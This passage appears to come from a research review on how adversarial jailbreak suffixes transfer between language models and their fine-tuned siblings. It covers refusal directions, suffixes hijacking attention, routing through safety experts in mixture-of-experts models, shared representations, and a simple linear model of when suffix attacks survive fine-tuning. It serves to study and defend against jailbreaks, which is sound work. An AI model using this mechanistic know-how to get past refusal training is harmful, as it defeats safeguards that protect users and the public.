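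The only cross-model comparison was between Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, described as the more aligned of the two models, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. When Llama's suffixes were used on Qwen, push and refusal connectivity had effects in the same direction as for Qwen's own suffixes. Qwen's suffixes had too few successes on Llama to show any significant effect.

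The asymmetry may come entirely from the target, since Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to jailbreak with its own suffixes. Alternatively, a well-defended source model may produce stronger suffixes. Testing both sets of suffixes on the same third model would separate the two explanations. The two models also come from different developers, and none of the four is a strict sibling of another, so the study can't show how well a push carries over from parent to child.

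All the regression results are correlations. Ball and colleagues also ran two kinds of intervention, which had much smaller effects. In the first, they had Vicuna rephrase the requests. Versions closer to the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak, but the correlation was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Some of the new versions put the request in a hypothetical scenario, which could also affect the model in other ways.

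Second, they altered the suffix search on Llama 3.2 to favour a larger push. The best of six settings raised success from 1.4% to 2.1% of 40,000 trials, while the two strongest settings lowered it to about 1%. A similar change for the orthogonal shift raised successes from 29 to 53 in 2,000 trials at its best setting, but three of its six settings reduced them. Huang and colleagues got a far larger gain from a related change on a different Llama model, so the size of the effect evidently depends heavily on the search method.

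### How the suffix takes over attention

A suffix can affect later tokens only through attention, the part of each layer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads (parallel units within the attention layers) in Qwen-1.8B-Chat that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally took information mainly from the harmful request, but when the adversarial suffix was present, they took it from the suffix instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply.

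In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied the same effect with 1,200 suffixes made on Gemma2-2B, each from a single request. They tested the suffixes on 741 harmful requests and defined a suffix's universality as the share of requests on which it succeeded. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. This agrees with the finding that a search on one request can produce a universal suffix.

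To find where the suffix acts, researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Blocking the path to the template tokens made almost every jailbreak fail. Most still failed when the researchers forced the answer to begin with an agreeable phrase, so the suffix does more than supply a compliant opening. The researchers then took 300 failed attacks and copied in the attention output at the template tokens from a successful attack on the same request, which made most of them succeed. These interventions on the model show that this path is necessary for nearly all the jailbreaks and often sufficient.

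The template tokens are a natural place for a suffix to act. According to *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026), the refusal signal depends mostly on the request's own tokens in the early layers, and more on the tokens after it in the middle layers. A suffix that controls what reaches the template tokens can therefore interfere with the refusal signal before the model starts to answer.

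Ben-Tov and colleagues measure this control with a dominance score. In a given layer, let yᵢ be the vector that token i contributes through attention to the last template token, and let Y be the sum of these vectors over all tokens. The dominance of a group of tokens T is

D(T) = ((Σ yᵢ over i in T) · Y) ÷ ‖Y‖².

The dominance scores of all the tokens add up to 1. If Y is (2, 0) and the suffix contributes (1.8, 0.5), the suffix's dominance is 3.6 ÷ 4 = 0.9, and the request and template tokens share the remaining 0.1.

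In the upper half of the layers, adversarial suffixes were about 1.5 times as dominant as other added text, including random characters, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. The harmful request's contribution almost disappeared. This would also explain why a suffix can work on very different requests, since hardly any information about the particular request reaches the point where refusal forms.

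Dominance correlates moderately with universality. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was strongest at layer 20, at 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The layer was chosen using ten requests, and the correlation was similar on twenty others. It also held among attacks that the model had refused, so it isn't just a by-product of success. It was absent in the first and last layers. Because the correlation is only moderate, many suffixes could still take over attention without being very universal.

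Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether dominance causes success by weakening it while the model was running. They took the attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens, picked the 1% with the highest attention scores, and cut those to a tenth of their size.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | −1.0 points |
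| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | −0.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | −0.6 points |

The matching starting rates come from the choice of test prompts, so they don't mean that the three models were equally vulnerable. The method doesn't require knowing in advance which tokens form the suffix, and it only slightly reduces the models' performance on ordinary tasks. The suffixes that failed were the original ones, and an attacker who searched with this protection switched on might find others that work.

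The opposite intervention, changing the search to favour suffixes that draw more attention, raised average universality from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1, and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5.

The dominance score measures the size of the suffix's contribution but not the direction in which it moves the activation, so Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open how dominance relates to refusal directions. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* offers a possible link. An attention sink is a token that later tokens attend to far more than its content justifies, and suffix tokens tend to become sinks. Strengthening their influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. These are maximums, so the typical effect may be much smaller. The study attributes the effect to changes along the refusal direction that accumulate from layer to layer.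 If that is correct, the attention shift causes the push that Ball and colleagues measured.

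## Does preserved routing explain the transfer?

Preserved routing may explain some of the transfer between mixture-of-experts siblings, but the supporting measurements come from the source models, not the siblings. According to this explanation, a model's refusals depend on a few safety experts, and a suffix makes the model comply by shifting the router away from them. It also holds that further training changes a model's answers more than its routing, so the same suffix shifts a sibling's router too.

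Xu and Belguith offer this explanation for their own transfer results. Fei and colleagues add that routing is a simpler, lower-dimensional target than the full output, which is more specific to one model because it combines the outputs of many experts. An attack aimed at the router should then transfer better than one aimed at the words of the answer.

This explanation has some merit. The router's scores are Wx, where x is the token's activation. If x has 2,048 numbers and the layer has 128 experts, the scores depend on at most 128 independent directions in x, so fine-tuning could move x along any of the other 1,920 without changing which experts the router selects. But x is computed by all the earlier layers, so the routing in layer 30 depends on the attention and experts in the 29 layers before it. Controlling the scores therefore means controlling much of the model, even though they are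 easy to compute from x. On fine-tuned variants, the attack aimed at the router also kept no larger a share of its effect than GCG, which does not target the router.

### Does refusal depend on a few experts?

The usual evidence comes from *SAFEx* (2025) and from SteerMoE, a method Fayyaz and colleagues published the same year. By Xu and Belguith's account, both studies found that refusals depend on a small subset of experts, and that disabling these experts while the model runs can bypass its safety training. When Xu and Belguith ran the two methods on their seven source models, average attack success rose from 7.1% to 33.3% with *SAFEx* and to 17.0% with SteerMoE, which had no effect on two of the models. Both methods often turned the answers into gibberish, which a judge shouldn't count as harmful, so these modest figures don't show that the experts were irrelevant to refusal.

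To find safety experts, Xu and Belguith ran each model on a refusal and on a harmful answer to the same request, and recorded which experts the router selected for each. An expert's safety differential is

Δ = (share of refusal tokens sent to the expert) − (share of harmful-answer tokens sent to the expert).

An expert that handles 30% of the tokens in refusals and 10% of those in harmful answers has a differential of 0.20. In DeepSeek-MoE, most experts had differentials close to zero, and a distinct minority had differentials above 0.15 or below -0.15.

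Using the same request for both texts removes differences between prompts, but the texts still differ in more than whether they comply. A refusal consists largely of apologies and general remarks, while a harmful answer contains a lot of practical detail. Some of the "safety experts" may therefore specialize in apologetic prose. Steering the router away from them could make a refusal harder to write even if the decision to refuse is made elsewhere in the model.

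An experiment by Fei and colleagues provides better support. They switched off experts in the Qwen1.5 chat model, with no adversarial text in the prompt. When they switched off the experts most often active on harmful requests, the model still refused 92% of the AdvBench requests. They then chose experts that were active on harmful requests but less active on harmful answers and ordinary questions. Switching these off cut refusals to 12%. In this model, at least, refusal seems to depend on particular experts, and measuring how often experts are active on harmful requests is a poor way to find them.

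"A few" may be the wrong description. Xu and Belguith treated a fifth of all expert positions (one expert in one layer) as safety experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, which has 128 experts in each of 48 layers, that is more than 1,200 positions. When they halved the proportion, average attack success fell from 69.3% to 17.0%. If only a few experts controlled refusal, the smaller set should have been nearly enough. The smaller set may have contained the important experts, with a suffix unable to affect them without affecting many others, but then the suffix results are weak evidence about how concentrated refusal is.

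In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) tested whether experts picked out by routing statistics also carry the refusal direction. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and OLMoE. For each model, they listed the experts whose selection rates differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. They then computed a refusal direction from each expert's own output and subtracted it while the model ran.

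On GPT-OSS, directions from the listed experts did better than directions from other experts picked at random. Without a system prompt, their average success rate was 32%, compared with 12% for directions from the random experts. On Mixtral and OLMoE, the listed experts had no significant advantage. With a short safety instruction in Mixtral's system prompt, directions from the listed experts did much worse than those from the random experts, at 4% compared with 21%.

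This doesn't directly contradict the results from locating experts by comparing answers, because Marbut and colleagues compared prompts. They suggest that this may have identified experts that detect harm, not the ones that produce refusals. Xu and Belguith also tried comparing prompts, and suffixes aimed at the experts they found that way averaged 30.5% attack success, less than half the rate they got by comparing answers.

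### Routing follows the topic more than the refusal

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) present a more serious challenge in *RASET*. Much as Xu and Belguith did, they ran models on a refusal and a compliant continuation of the same harmful request, but they measured how similar the routing was overall. For each layer, they listed the eight experts with the most routing weight across the whole of each continuation and counted how many appeared on both lists. As a control, they compared refusals of different requests.

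| Model | Experts in common: refusal and compliance, same request | Experts in common: refusals of different requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 7.92 of 8 | 5.34 of 8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.18 of 8 | 6.71 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7.84 of 8 | 5.79 of 8 |

Zhang and colleagues also put an instruction to refuse in front of harmless coding and translation requests. This left more than seven of the eight experts unchanged. Between coding and translation requests that both had the instruction, only 2.93 of the eight experts were the same. They conclude that routing mainly follows the topic, and that refusal arises inside the experts the router would choose for that topic anyway.

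If that is right, a sibling could keep its parent's routing perfectly and still lose the parent's refusals, or gain new ones, because the experts' weights had changed. Preserved routing would then be a poor predictor of whether a suffix transfers.

The figures still don't rule out safety experts. On Qwen3, an average of 0.82 of the eight experts per layer differed between refusal and compliance. That is about 39 differences over 48 layers, and a small set of important experts could easily be among them. The control on Qwen3 was not much higher, at 1.29. Because the lists pool all the tokens of a continuation, they can also miss an expert that matters for only a few tokens, such as those at the start of the answer.

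So the two sets of findings are compatible if refused and answered requests take largely the same route, with small but important differences. They don't fit the idea of a separate refusal pathway that a suffix can close.

### How far does the suffix move the router?

Xu and Belguith measured routing on the source models with and without the suffix. At the last token of the prompt, the suffix reduced the total routing weight on the safety experts by 28.75% on average. During the answer, the frequency with which the router selected those experts fell by 23.44%. Both percentages appear to be relative changes.

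The table lists these shifts alongside the attack success rates. The last column is for suffixes made with only the parts of the method that target routing, leaving out the part that discourages refusal wording.

| Source model | Safety experts, before the answer | Safety experts, during the answer | ASR: without → with suffix | ASR with routing parts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | −65.7% | −30.9% | 0.0% → 70.6% | 30.3% |
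| Pangu-Pro-MoE-72B | −40.4% | −26.4% | 5.2% → 55.9% | 19.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE chat model | −31.3% | −66.8% | 4.2% → 87.2% | 47.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | −30.7% | −7.0% | 14.6% → 75.1% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B-Chat | −30.5% | −17.5% | 19.8% → 89.1% | 40.9% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE-Instruct | −7.3% | −8.7% | 3.2% → 34.7% | 17.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct | +4.6% | −6.9% | 2.6% → 72.2% | 17.8% |

The shift before the answer correlates only weakly with attack success, at about 0.25 across the seven models. With so few models, the correlation would have to be about 0.75 to be distinguishable from chance. Even that correlation depends on Phi-3.5, which has both a small shift and a low success rate. Without Phi-3.5, it is slightly negative.

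Hunyuan is hard to reconcile with the routing explanation, because its routing weight on safety experts rose by 4.64%, yet the suffix succeeded on 72.2% of requests. Xu and Belguith explain this as a delayed shift, in which the suffix stopped Hunyuan from opening with a refusal, and the agreeable opening then moved the router away from the safety experts as the answer went on. That may well be what happened, but it would mean that the wording changed before the routing did, which is the reverse of the order in the routing explanation.

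The shift during the answer is weaker evidence than it looks. Safety experts are by definition less active in harmful answers, so any jailbreak that gets a harmful answer will tend to reduce their use. The measurement before the answer avoids this problem, but the search was designed partly to lower the routing weight at that token, so the fall shows that the search succeeded in doing this on most models. Measuring the same token with a GCG suffix, or with suffixes that changed the routing but failed to get a harmful answer, would help to show whether the shift produces the harmful answers.

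### What happens when parts of the method are missing?

The last column of the table shows that average attack success drops from 69.3% to 29.1% without the part aimed at refusal wording. The routing parts alone therefore account for 22 points of the 62-point increase over the 7.1% baseline. Models steered only by their routing often went back to a standard refusal within the first few words.

The same column also gives some support to the routing explanation, because Phi-3.5 and Hunyuan, whose routing hardly moved before the answer, have the two lowest success rates. Hunyuan's rate falls from 72.2% in the full attack to 17.8%, which suggests that the higher rate came mostly from suppressing refusal wording.

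Xu and Belguith removed the other two parts in turn. Without the part that steers towards experts active in harmful answers, the average is 50.2%. Without the part that steers away from safety experts, it falls to 7.1%, the same as with no attack, but on six of the seven models more than half of the answers had become disordered or irrelevant. Those answers couldn't be harmful whether or not the model would otherwise have refused, so the drop doesn't prove that avoiding safety experts is essential. The missing test would use a suffix that only discourages refusal wording and leaves the router alone.

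Fei and colleagues run nearly that test on one model, the Qwen1.5 chat model. They score each prompt's routing, and a lower score means the routing is closer to the pattern they associate with useful harmful answers. The results below are for AdvBench.

| Text added to the request | Routing score | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.95 | 0% |
| GCG suffix | 3.91 | 76% |
| Misrouter prefix | 3.78 | 96% |
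| FFA (handwritten) | 3.70 | 52% |
| Misrouter prefix, aimed at routing only | 3.52 | 36% |
| WildPrompt (jailbreaks collected online) | 3.47 | 64% |
| Jailbroken (handwritten) | 3.47 | 40% |

GCG jailbroke the model on three quarters of the requests but hardly changed the routing score. The prefix designed only to change routing moved the score much more but succeeded half as often. The WildPrompt and Jailbroken prompts moved it slightly more than that prefix did, though they weren't designed to affect routing. This makes sense if routing depends on the topic, since a long role-play changes what the prompt is about.

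The score adds up preferences over all the experts, so a change in the few that matter most might barely affect it. Still, changing the routing is evidently not enough to jailbreak this model, and by this score it isn't necessary either. It does seem to help. The full Misrouter prefix did better than GCG, and Fei and colleagues found that dropping the routing target halfway through the search lowered success from 96% to 88%.

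### How stable is routing under fine-tuning?

Small changes in the router's scores need not change its selection at all. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.2, and the router selects two. If fine-tuning shifts each score by at most 0.2, the second expert can fall no lower than 1.3 and the third can rise no higher than 1.1, so the selection stays the same. In general, if no score moves by more than ε, the selection is safe as long as

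(lowest selected score) − (highest unselected score) > 2ε.

Here the gap is 0.6 and 2ε is 0.4. With shifts of up to 0.35, the third expert could overtake the second.

Leaving the router's own weights alone doesn't guarantee small shifts. If fine-tuning changes the router matrix by ΔW and the activation reaching it by Δx, the new scores are

(W + ΔW)(x + Δx) = Wx + WΔx + ΔW(x + Δx).

Even if ΔW is zero, the scores move by WΔx because training has altered the attention and the experts in earlier layers. A changed selection in one layer then changes the activations that reach the next. If each of 48 layers independently had a 95% chance of keeping its selection for a given token, only about 9% of tokens would follow exactly the same route. But a suffix may still transfer if only the parts of the route that affect refusal are preserved.

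Transfer depends on the gap with the suffix in place, which may be much smaller than the gap for ordinary text. If the second expert in the example, with a score of 1.5, is a safety expert, and the suffix lowers its score to 0.8 on the source model, the expert at 0.9 takes its place. The gap is then only 0.1, so shifts of up to 0.2, which were too small to change the routing of the plain request, could bring the safety expert back. The suffix can therefore fail on a sibling that keeps its parent's routing on everyday prompts.

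In real models, the gaps between experts' scores can be small. The router in GPT-OSS-20B selects four experts, and Marbut and colleagues found that the highest-scoring one has only 1.1 times the routing weight of the fourth. The ratio of two weights is e raised to the difference of their scores, so the first and fourth scores differ by only about 0.1. Together the four selected experts hold 15% of the routing weight, compared with the 12.5% they would hold if it were spread evenly over all 32 experts. The experts just below the cut-off probably score only slightly lower.

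The nearest measurements of how far fine-tuning moves the scores do not compare language models before and after ordinary fine-tuning. *AME-TS* (2026) tracked routing during the fine-tuning of mixture-of-experts models that forecast time series. In a standard model, the share of tokens that kept their original top expert fell from about 73% to about 40%. Routing was much more stable in a model whose pretraining had included guidance for the router, even without that guidance during fine-tuning. The amount of drift evidently depends on how the model first learned to route.

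Routing in a language model might drift less, and tracking only the top expert overstates the change. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compared routing under two ways of training a model with eight active experts. The top expert differed for 13.62% of tokens, but only 7.08% of the selected experts did, or about 0.57 of the eight per token. Many of the changes only reordered the same eight experts.

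That study also swapped routers between the trained models and found that they performed best when the router and experts had adapted to each other. This matters for the routing explanation because an expert's function can change while its place in the router's ranking stays the same. For example, a sibling might send the same tokens to expert 17 as its parent does, but that expert may no longer contribute to refusals after fine-tuning.

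### Nobody reported the siblings' routing

Xu and Belguith report attack success but no routing measurements for their sibling experiments. They take the suffix's success on notux and the Qwen3 Thinking model as a sign that post-training left the routing largely intact, so that success can't also be evidence that intact routing made the suffix work. Fei and colleagues likewise report routing scores for their source models but only success rates for the fine-tuned variants. They expect the variants to keep similar routing because they share the source's design and initial weights, which is reasonable, but the reported results don't confirm it.

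If preserved routing explains the transfer, the suffix should reproduce the source model's routing shift more closely on the Wikihow variant, which kept 78% of the source's rise in attack success, than on notux, which kept 29%. All these models have open weights, so anyone with enough computing power could test this prediction.

The explanation fits the Wikihow variant best, which is surprising because that variant never went through the chat model's safety training. It may well have inherited the same routing from pretraining. But the experts that the chat model uses to refuse would have learned much of that role during safety training. For the suffix to work in the proposed way, the variant's experts must have learned a similar role from pretraining text alone.

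### Dense models have no router

Tan and colleagues found that fine-tuned dense models also inherit part of their parents' weakness. Dense models have no router, so some other inherited property must be enough for transfer in their case. If that property lies in the attention layers or the activations, mixture-of-experts models have it too. The transfer of GCG suffixes to mixture-of-experts variants is consistent with this, since the GCG search does not take routing into account.

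In tests by Fei and colleagues, the Misrouter prefix, made on Phi-3.5-MoE to steer its router, raised attack success on Phi-4 from 0% to 6% on AdvBench. Phi-4 is a dense model with no router, so routing can't explain the increase. Six per cent is only three requests out of fifty, but the prefix produced no larger gain over plain requests on any of the other services tested.

Some of the refusal mechanism in mixture-of-experts models also lies outside the experts. When Marbut and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the whole output of one layer, the models answered between 66% and 94% of harmful requests, depending on the model and system prompt. That output combines the contributions of the experts, the layer's attention and earlier layers. Removing a single expert's direction at the same place was 54% as successful on average. On OLMoE, removing one expert's direction worked almost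 as well as removing the direction from the whole layer's output. On Mixtral, it worked no better than leaving the model unchanged, although targeting an expert elsewhere in the model sometimes worked much better.

At the fixed location, interventions on experts recovered 76% of the full effect without a system prompt and 46% with one that contained safety instructions, so more of the effect bypassed the experts when those instructions were present. Marbut and colleagues suspect that attention carries the refusals that come from such instructions, while the experts store what the model learned in training, but they did not test attention separately. Commercial products usually have a system prompt, so their refusals may depend less on experts than tests of models without one suggest.

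Routing could still contribute to transfer between mixture-of-experts models, alongside the mechanisms that operate in dense models. But a change in routing could also be a by-product of those mechanisms. The router computes its scores from the activations, so a suffix that takes over attention and weakens the refusal signal, as suffixes do in dense models, would probably change the scores too. Researchers would then see safety experts receive less weight during successful attacks, even if that reduction had no effect on the answer.

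An experiment on the siblings could tell these possibilities apart. For each request, a researcher would record which experts the sibling selects without the suffix, then add the suffix but force the sibling to keep using those experts. If the refusals return, the suffix was working through the router; otherwise, it was working through something else. The reverse test would remove the suffix but force the sibling to use the experts it selected with the suffix, then check whether the refusal disappears. Running both tests with a GCG suffix as well would show whether routing matters only for attacks designed to target it.

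## Do shared internal representations explain the transfer?

Shared representations explain the transfer between siblings better than shared routing does, because they can also account for transfer between dense models, which have no routing. A model's representation of a text is the pattern of activations it computes for that text. If fine-tuning leaves most of this pattern in place, a suffix that moves a request's representation away from refusal in the parent should do much the same in the variant. There is reasonable evidence that similar representations help jailbreaks transfer between unrelated models. There is less evidence for siblings, and the explanation does not yet predict which siblings will resist a transferred suffix.

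### Measuring how alike two models are

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 ready-made jailbreak strategies to StrongREJECT's 313 requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and the StrongREJECT judge scored the roughly two million answers from 0 to 1.

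Models of different widths have activations of different lengths, so nobody can compare them number by number. Angell and colleagues compared neighbourhoods instead. They ran each model on 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca and recorded the activation at the last token, four fifths of the way through the layers. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is then

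(neighbour pairs found in both models) ÷ (neighbour pairs found in either model).

If two models share 60 of every 100 neighbours, their similarity is 60 ÷ 140, or about 0.43. Random neighbours would give about 0.005. Values above 0.5 were rare.

They defined a jailbreak's strength as its average score over the ten answers, and counted it as a success on the target if the best of the ten scored at least 0.5. A jailbreak that scores 0.8 once and 0 nine times has a strength of only 0.08 but still counts as a success. For each pair of models, they calculated how often a jailbreak that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than one that failed, which would be 50% by chance.

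Strength on the source model predicted transfer well for all the most similar pairs and for some dissimilar ones, so high similarity seems to be enough for this kind of transfer but not necessary. The final version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* concludes that similarity and strength "systematically shape transfer". In a recorded talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the correlation between similarity and transfer loose.

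The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which makes 15 distinct pairs, and three of the six are Llama models with 70 billion weights. A few closely related models could therefore produce much of that trend. Models from the same family were also generally more similar, and they may share training data, which could make them vulnerable to the same jailbreaks for other reasons.

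The measure of transfer is also limited, because it shows whether jailbreaks rank in the same order on two models, not how many work. Some strategies work on many models and others on hardly any. The final version reports, for example, that persona prompts transferred far more often than ciphers. Even unrelated models should therefore agree on the order to some extent.

Most of this evidence comes from ready-made jailbreaks, and gibberish suffixes might behave differently. However, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) extracted a vector from one type of jailbreak and used it to weaken quite different types. This suggests that those types rely partly on the same internal mechanism, which is some reason to expect that gibberish suffixes do too.

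A listener at Angell's talk objected that a model will represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet refuse very different things. This objection matters more for sibling models. Angell accepted that such counterexamples exist, and replied that they make a correlation based on harmless prompts alone more impressive.

That is a fair defence of the general finding, but it makes the similarity measure a poor guide to transfer within a model family. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on several models fine-tuned from the pretrained Llama 2 7B almost never worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat, although these siblings would probably score high on similarity. To predict transfer between siblings, researchers would need to compare the models' activations on harmful requests, with and without the suffix.

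### Making two models more alike

Angell and colleagues also tested whether similarity causes transfer by making two models more similar. They chose a target model and trained a source model from another family to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. The training data also included some of the source's own refusals, because the source would otherwise have stopped refusing. It included none of the target's answers to harmful requests.

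Training one model to imitate another made their internal representations more similar in all three pairs tested. When Qwen2.5-14B imitated Gemma-2-27B, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 common neighbours in every 100 to about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training. The 10,000 instructions used to measure similarity were part of the training data, so the gain on new text may be smaller.

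Angell and colleagues first tested transfer on the same 10,329 prompts as before. They took the prompts that were strong on the source model and averaged their success on the target model. This average rose during training for all three pairs.

But neither the prompts nor the target had changed, so no prompt had become better at jailbreaking the target. The average rose because a different set of prompts was now strong on the source. For example, a persona prompt called AIM scored almost 0.9 on Qwen2.5-7B but did poorly on Llama-3.1-8B. After Qwen had imitated Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse AIM as well. AIM prompts then dropped out of the strong set, which raised the average. The result is still useful because the source had become a better stand-in for the target.

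The second test is closer to a causal test because it used new attacks. Angell and colleagues searched for suffixes on each source model before and after the imitation training. Suffixes found after the training transferred better in every comparison. They reported a marginal gain for the smallest pair of models, a gain of almost 50% for the next, and a larger gain for the largest.

This supports the idea that greater similarity leads to more transfer, but imitation changes more than a model's representations. The source also picks up the target's writing style, and a suffix may work on the target because it fits that style. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a student model trained only on harmless answers may still acquire unwanted traits from its teacher. The AIM result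 looks like a beneficial case of such transfer, since Qwen became more resistant to a jailbreak without any training on Llama's refusals.

The three main experiments lack a useful control, which is to train the source for just as long on a third model's answers. If suffixes from that source transferred to the original target equally well, similarity to that target couldn't be the reason. The experiments also used the best saved version of each trained source, which may exaggerate the gain.

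Angell and colleagues found that training one model to imitate another from the same family hardly changed their similarity. In one example, a Llama model with 3 billion weights was trained to imitate one with 8 billion. They suggest that training can align two models only up to some limit, and that members of a family may start close to it. Siblings fine-tuned from the same base model inherit their similarity, so what matters for them is how much of it fine-tuning removes.

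### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activations

How much the internal geometry matters depends on where the attack enters the model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks on the input, such as a suffix, from attacks that alter the activations directly. Its mathematical argument uses two networks that compute the same function in different internal coordinates.

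The first network turns an input x into activations φ(x) and computes its output as

f(x) = w · φ(x).

The second has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Its output is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x),

which is the same for every x. Any change to the input therefore affects both networks equally.

Suppose we instead add a shift δ to the activations. The first network's output changes by w · δ, and the second's by w · (Qδ). If w = (1, 0), δ = (1, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, then Qδ = (0, 1), so the first output changes by 1 and the second doesn't change.

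With many dimensions and a random rotation, an attack on the activations almost always loses nearly all its effect, and half the time it pushes in the wrong direction. For H dimensions, the size of the effect after the rotation averages about √(2 ÷ πH) of the original, which is 1.2% when H is 4,096. At that H, the chance of keeping even a tenth of the effect is below three in a billion.

The proof assumes that both networks give the same output for every input, including gibberish, so it does not show that suffixes must transfer between siblings. A parent and its variant may give the same output for almost all ordinary prompts but different outputs for a request with a suffix. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

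Their experiments nevertheless fit the argument well. They trained ten image classifiers with the same design and data but different random starting weights. Patterns added to the images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that weren't used to make them. Patterns added to the inner layers mostly failed on those networks, though those added to the first layer occasionally transferred.

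The language model experiments used soft prompts, which are lists of vectors fed straight into the model in place of words. They covered eight models, grouped by activation width. A soft prompt that jailbroke one model almost never worked on another.

In contrast, soft prompts transferred consistently between 13 checkpoints that Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned from one 3-billion-weight Llama model on three public datasets. Many worked as well on the target as on the source. The average cosine similarity between two checkpoints' activations for the same text was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

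They also used a second measure, CKA, which compares the overall arrangement of the activations and ignores rotation. It was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned checkpoints, but it also reached 0.99 for some of the unrelated pairs. Two models can evidently arrange texts in nearly the same way and still use different coordinates. The neighbour measure from the previous experiments also ignores rotation, so a high score on it doesn't mean that a soft prompt would transfer.

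These results suggest that the aligned coordinates come from shared starting weights. The image classifiers had the same design and data, but their inner layers did not align. However, the comparison is between two very different kinds of network, and the Llama checkpoints were fine-tuned for at most 800 steps. The soft prompts also varied widely in how well they worked on their own source models.

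Siblings therefore behave similarly and have similar geometry, and either could help an attack transfer. Gupta and colleagues found some sign of this with ordinary text suffixes on 16 vision-language models. They searched for each suffix on two of the models, and its success rate on the other 14 ranged from 0% to 100%. Success tended to be higher on models built on the same language model as the two source models, while having the same image component made little or no difference.

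Their account also offers a reason why image jailbreaks failed to transfer between such models in earlier work. Each vision-language model has its own adapter, which converts image features into vectors for the language model, and these adapters produced dissimilar vectors. An adversarial image made for one model therefore acts on another like a soft prompt in unfamiliar coordinates. When Gupta and colleagues altered the vectors after the adapter, the attacks transferred. A retitled version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, calls geometric alignment "the deciding mechanism". The experiments better support the original claim that alignment is one sufficient condition among possible others.

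Even soft prompts carry over to fine-tuned checkpoints, so it is odd that plain text suffixes kept only 44% of their success on the dense variants in *One Leak Away*. Soft prompts may move the activations further past the refusal threshold, because a search can adjust vectors more finely than whole tokens. The parent models and the fine-tuning also differed, which may explain some of the gap.

### When does a suffix survive fine-tuning?

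A simple linear model shows how a suffix can fail on a sibling whose geometry has barely changed. Let h be the activation for a harmful request, and suppose the parent refuses when its refusal score, w · h, is above a threshold t. A suffix shifts the activation by s. The parent complies if w · (h + s) is below t, and the margin is the distance below it:

m = t − w · (h + s).

Fine-tuning changes the refusal direction from w to w + d. If the activations and the threshold stay the same, the variant complies when

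(w + d) · (h + s) < t,

which is the same as

d · (h + s) < m.

Suppose a parent has w = (1, 0) and t = 4, and a request has h = (7, 1). The suffixes s = (−4, 3) and s = (−4, 0) both lower the parent's score by 4, but the first also moves the activation perpendicular to w. The table gives the refusal scores for the parent and two invented variants.

| Model | d | No suffix | First suffix | Second suffix |
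|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | (0, 0) | 7.0, refuses | 3.0, complies | 3.0, complies |
| Variant A | (0.1, 0.1) | 7.8, refuses | 3.7, complies | 3.4, complies |
| Variant B | (0, 0.3) | 7.3, refuses | 4.2, refuses | 3.3, complies |

Both variants refuse the plain request, and variant B's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the parent's. Yet the first suffix fails on B, because its shift orthogonal to the parent's direction partly counteracts its push along B's. If real models behave this way, then among suffixes that push equally far along the parent's direction, those with a smaller orthogonal shift should transfer more reliably to siblings.

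If ‖d‖ × ‖h + s‖ is less than m, a suffix survives whatever the direction of d. Otherwise, survival depends on that direction. Fine-tuning on tax law doesn't specifically train the model to raise the score of requests with suffixes, so in a space with thousands of dimensions, d · (h + s) will often be small. Safety training can produce a d that makes it large, which may be why the defensive LoRA adapters in *Snare* stopped nearly all transfer.

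In practice, fine-tuning also changes the activations. If it moves the shifted activation by a further e, the score changes by (w + d) · e. The changes to the activations and the refusal direction can cancel out. For example, rotating both together would make d very large but leave every score unchanged. A small d therefore helps a suffix transfer but isn't essential.

### Can the parent's activations predict transfer?

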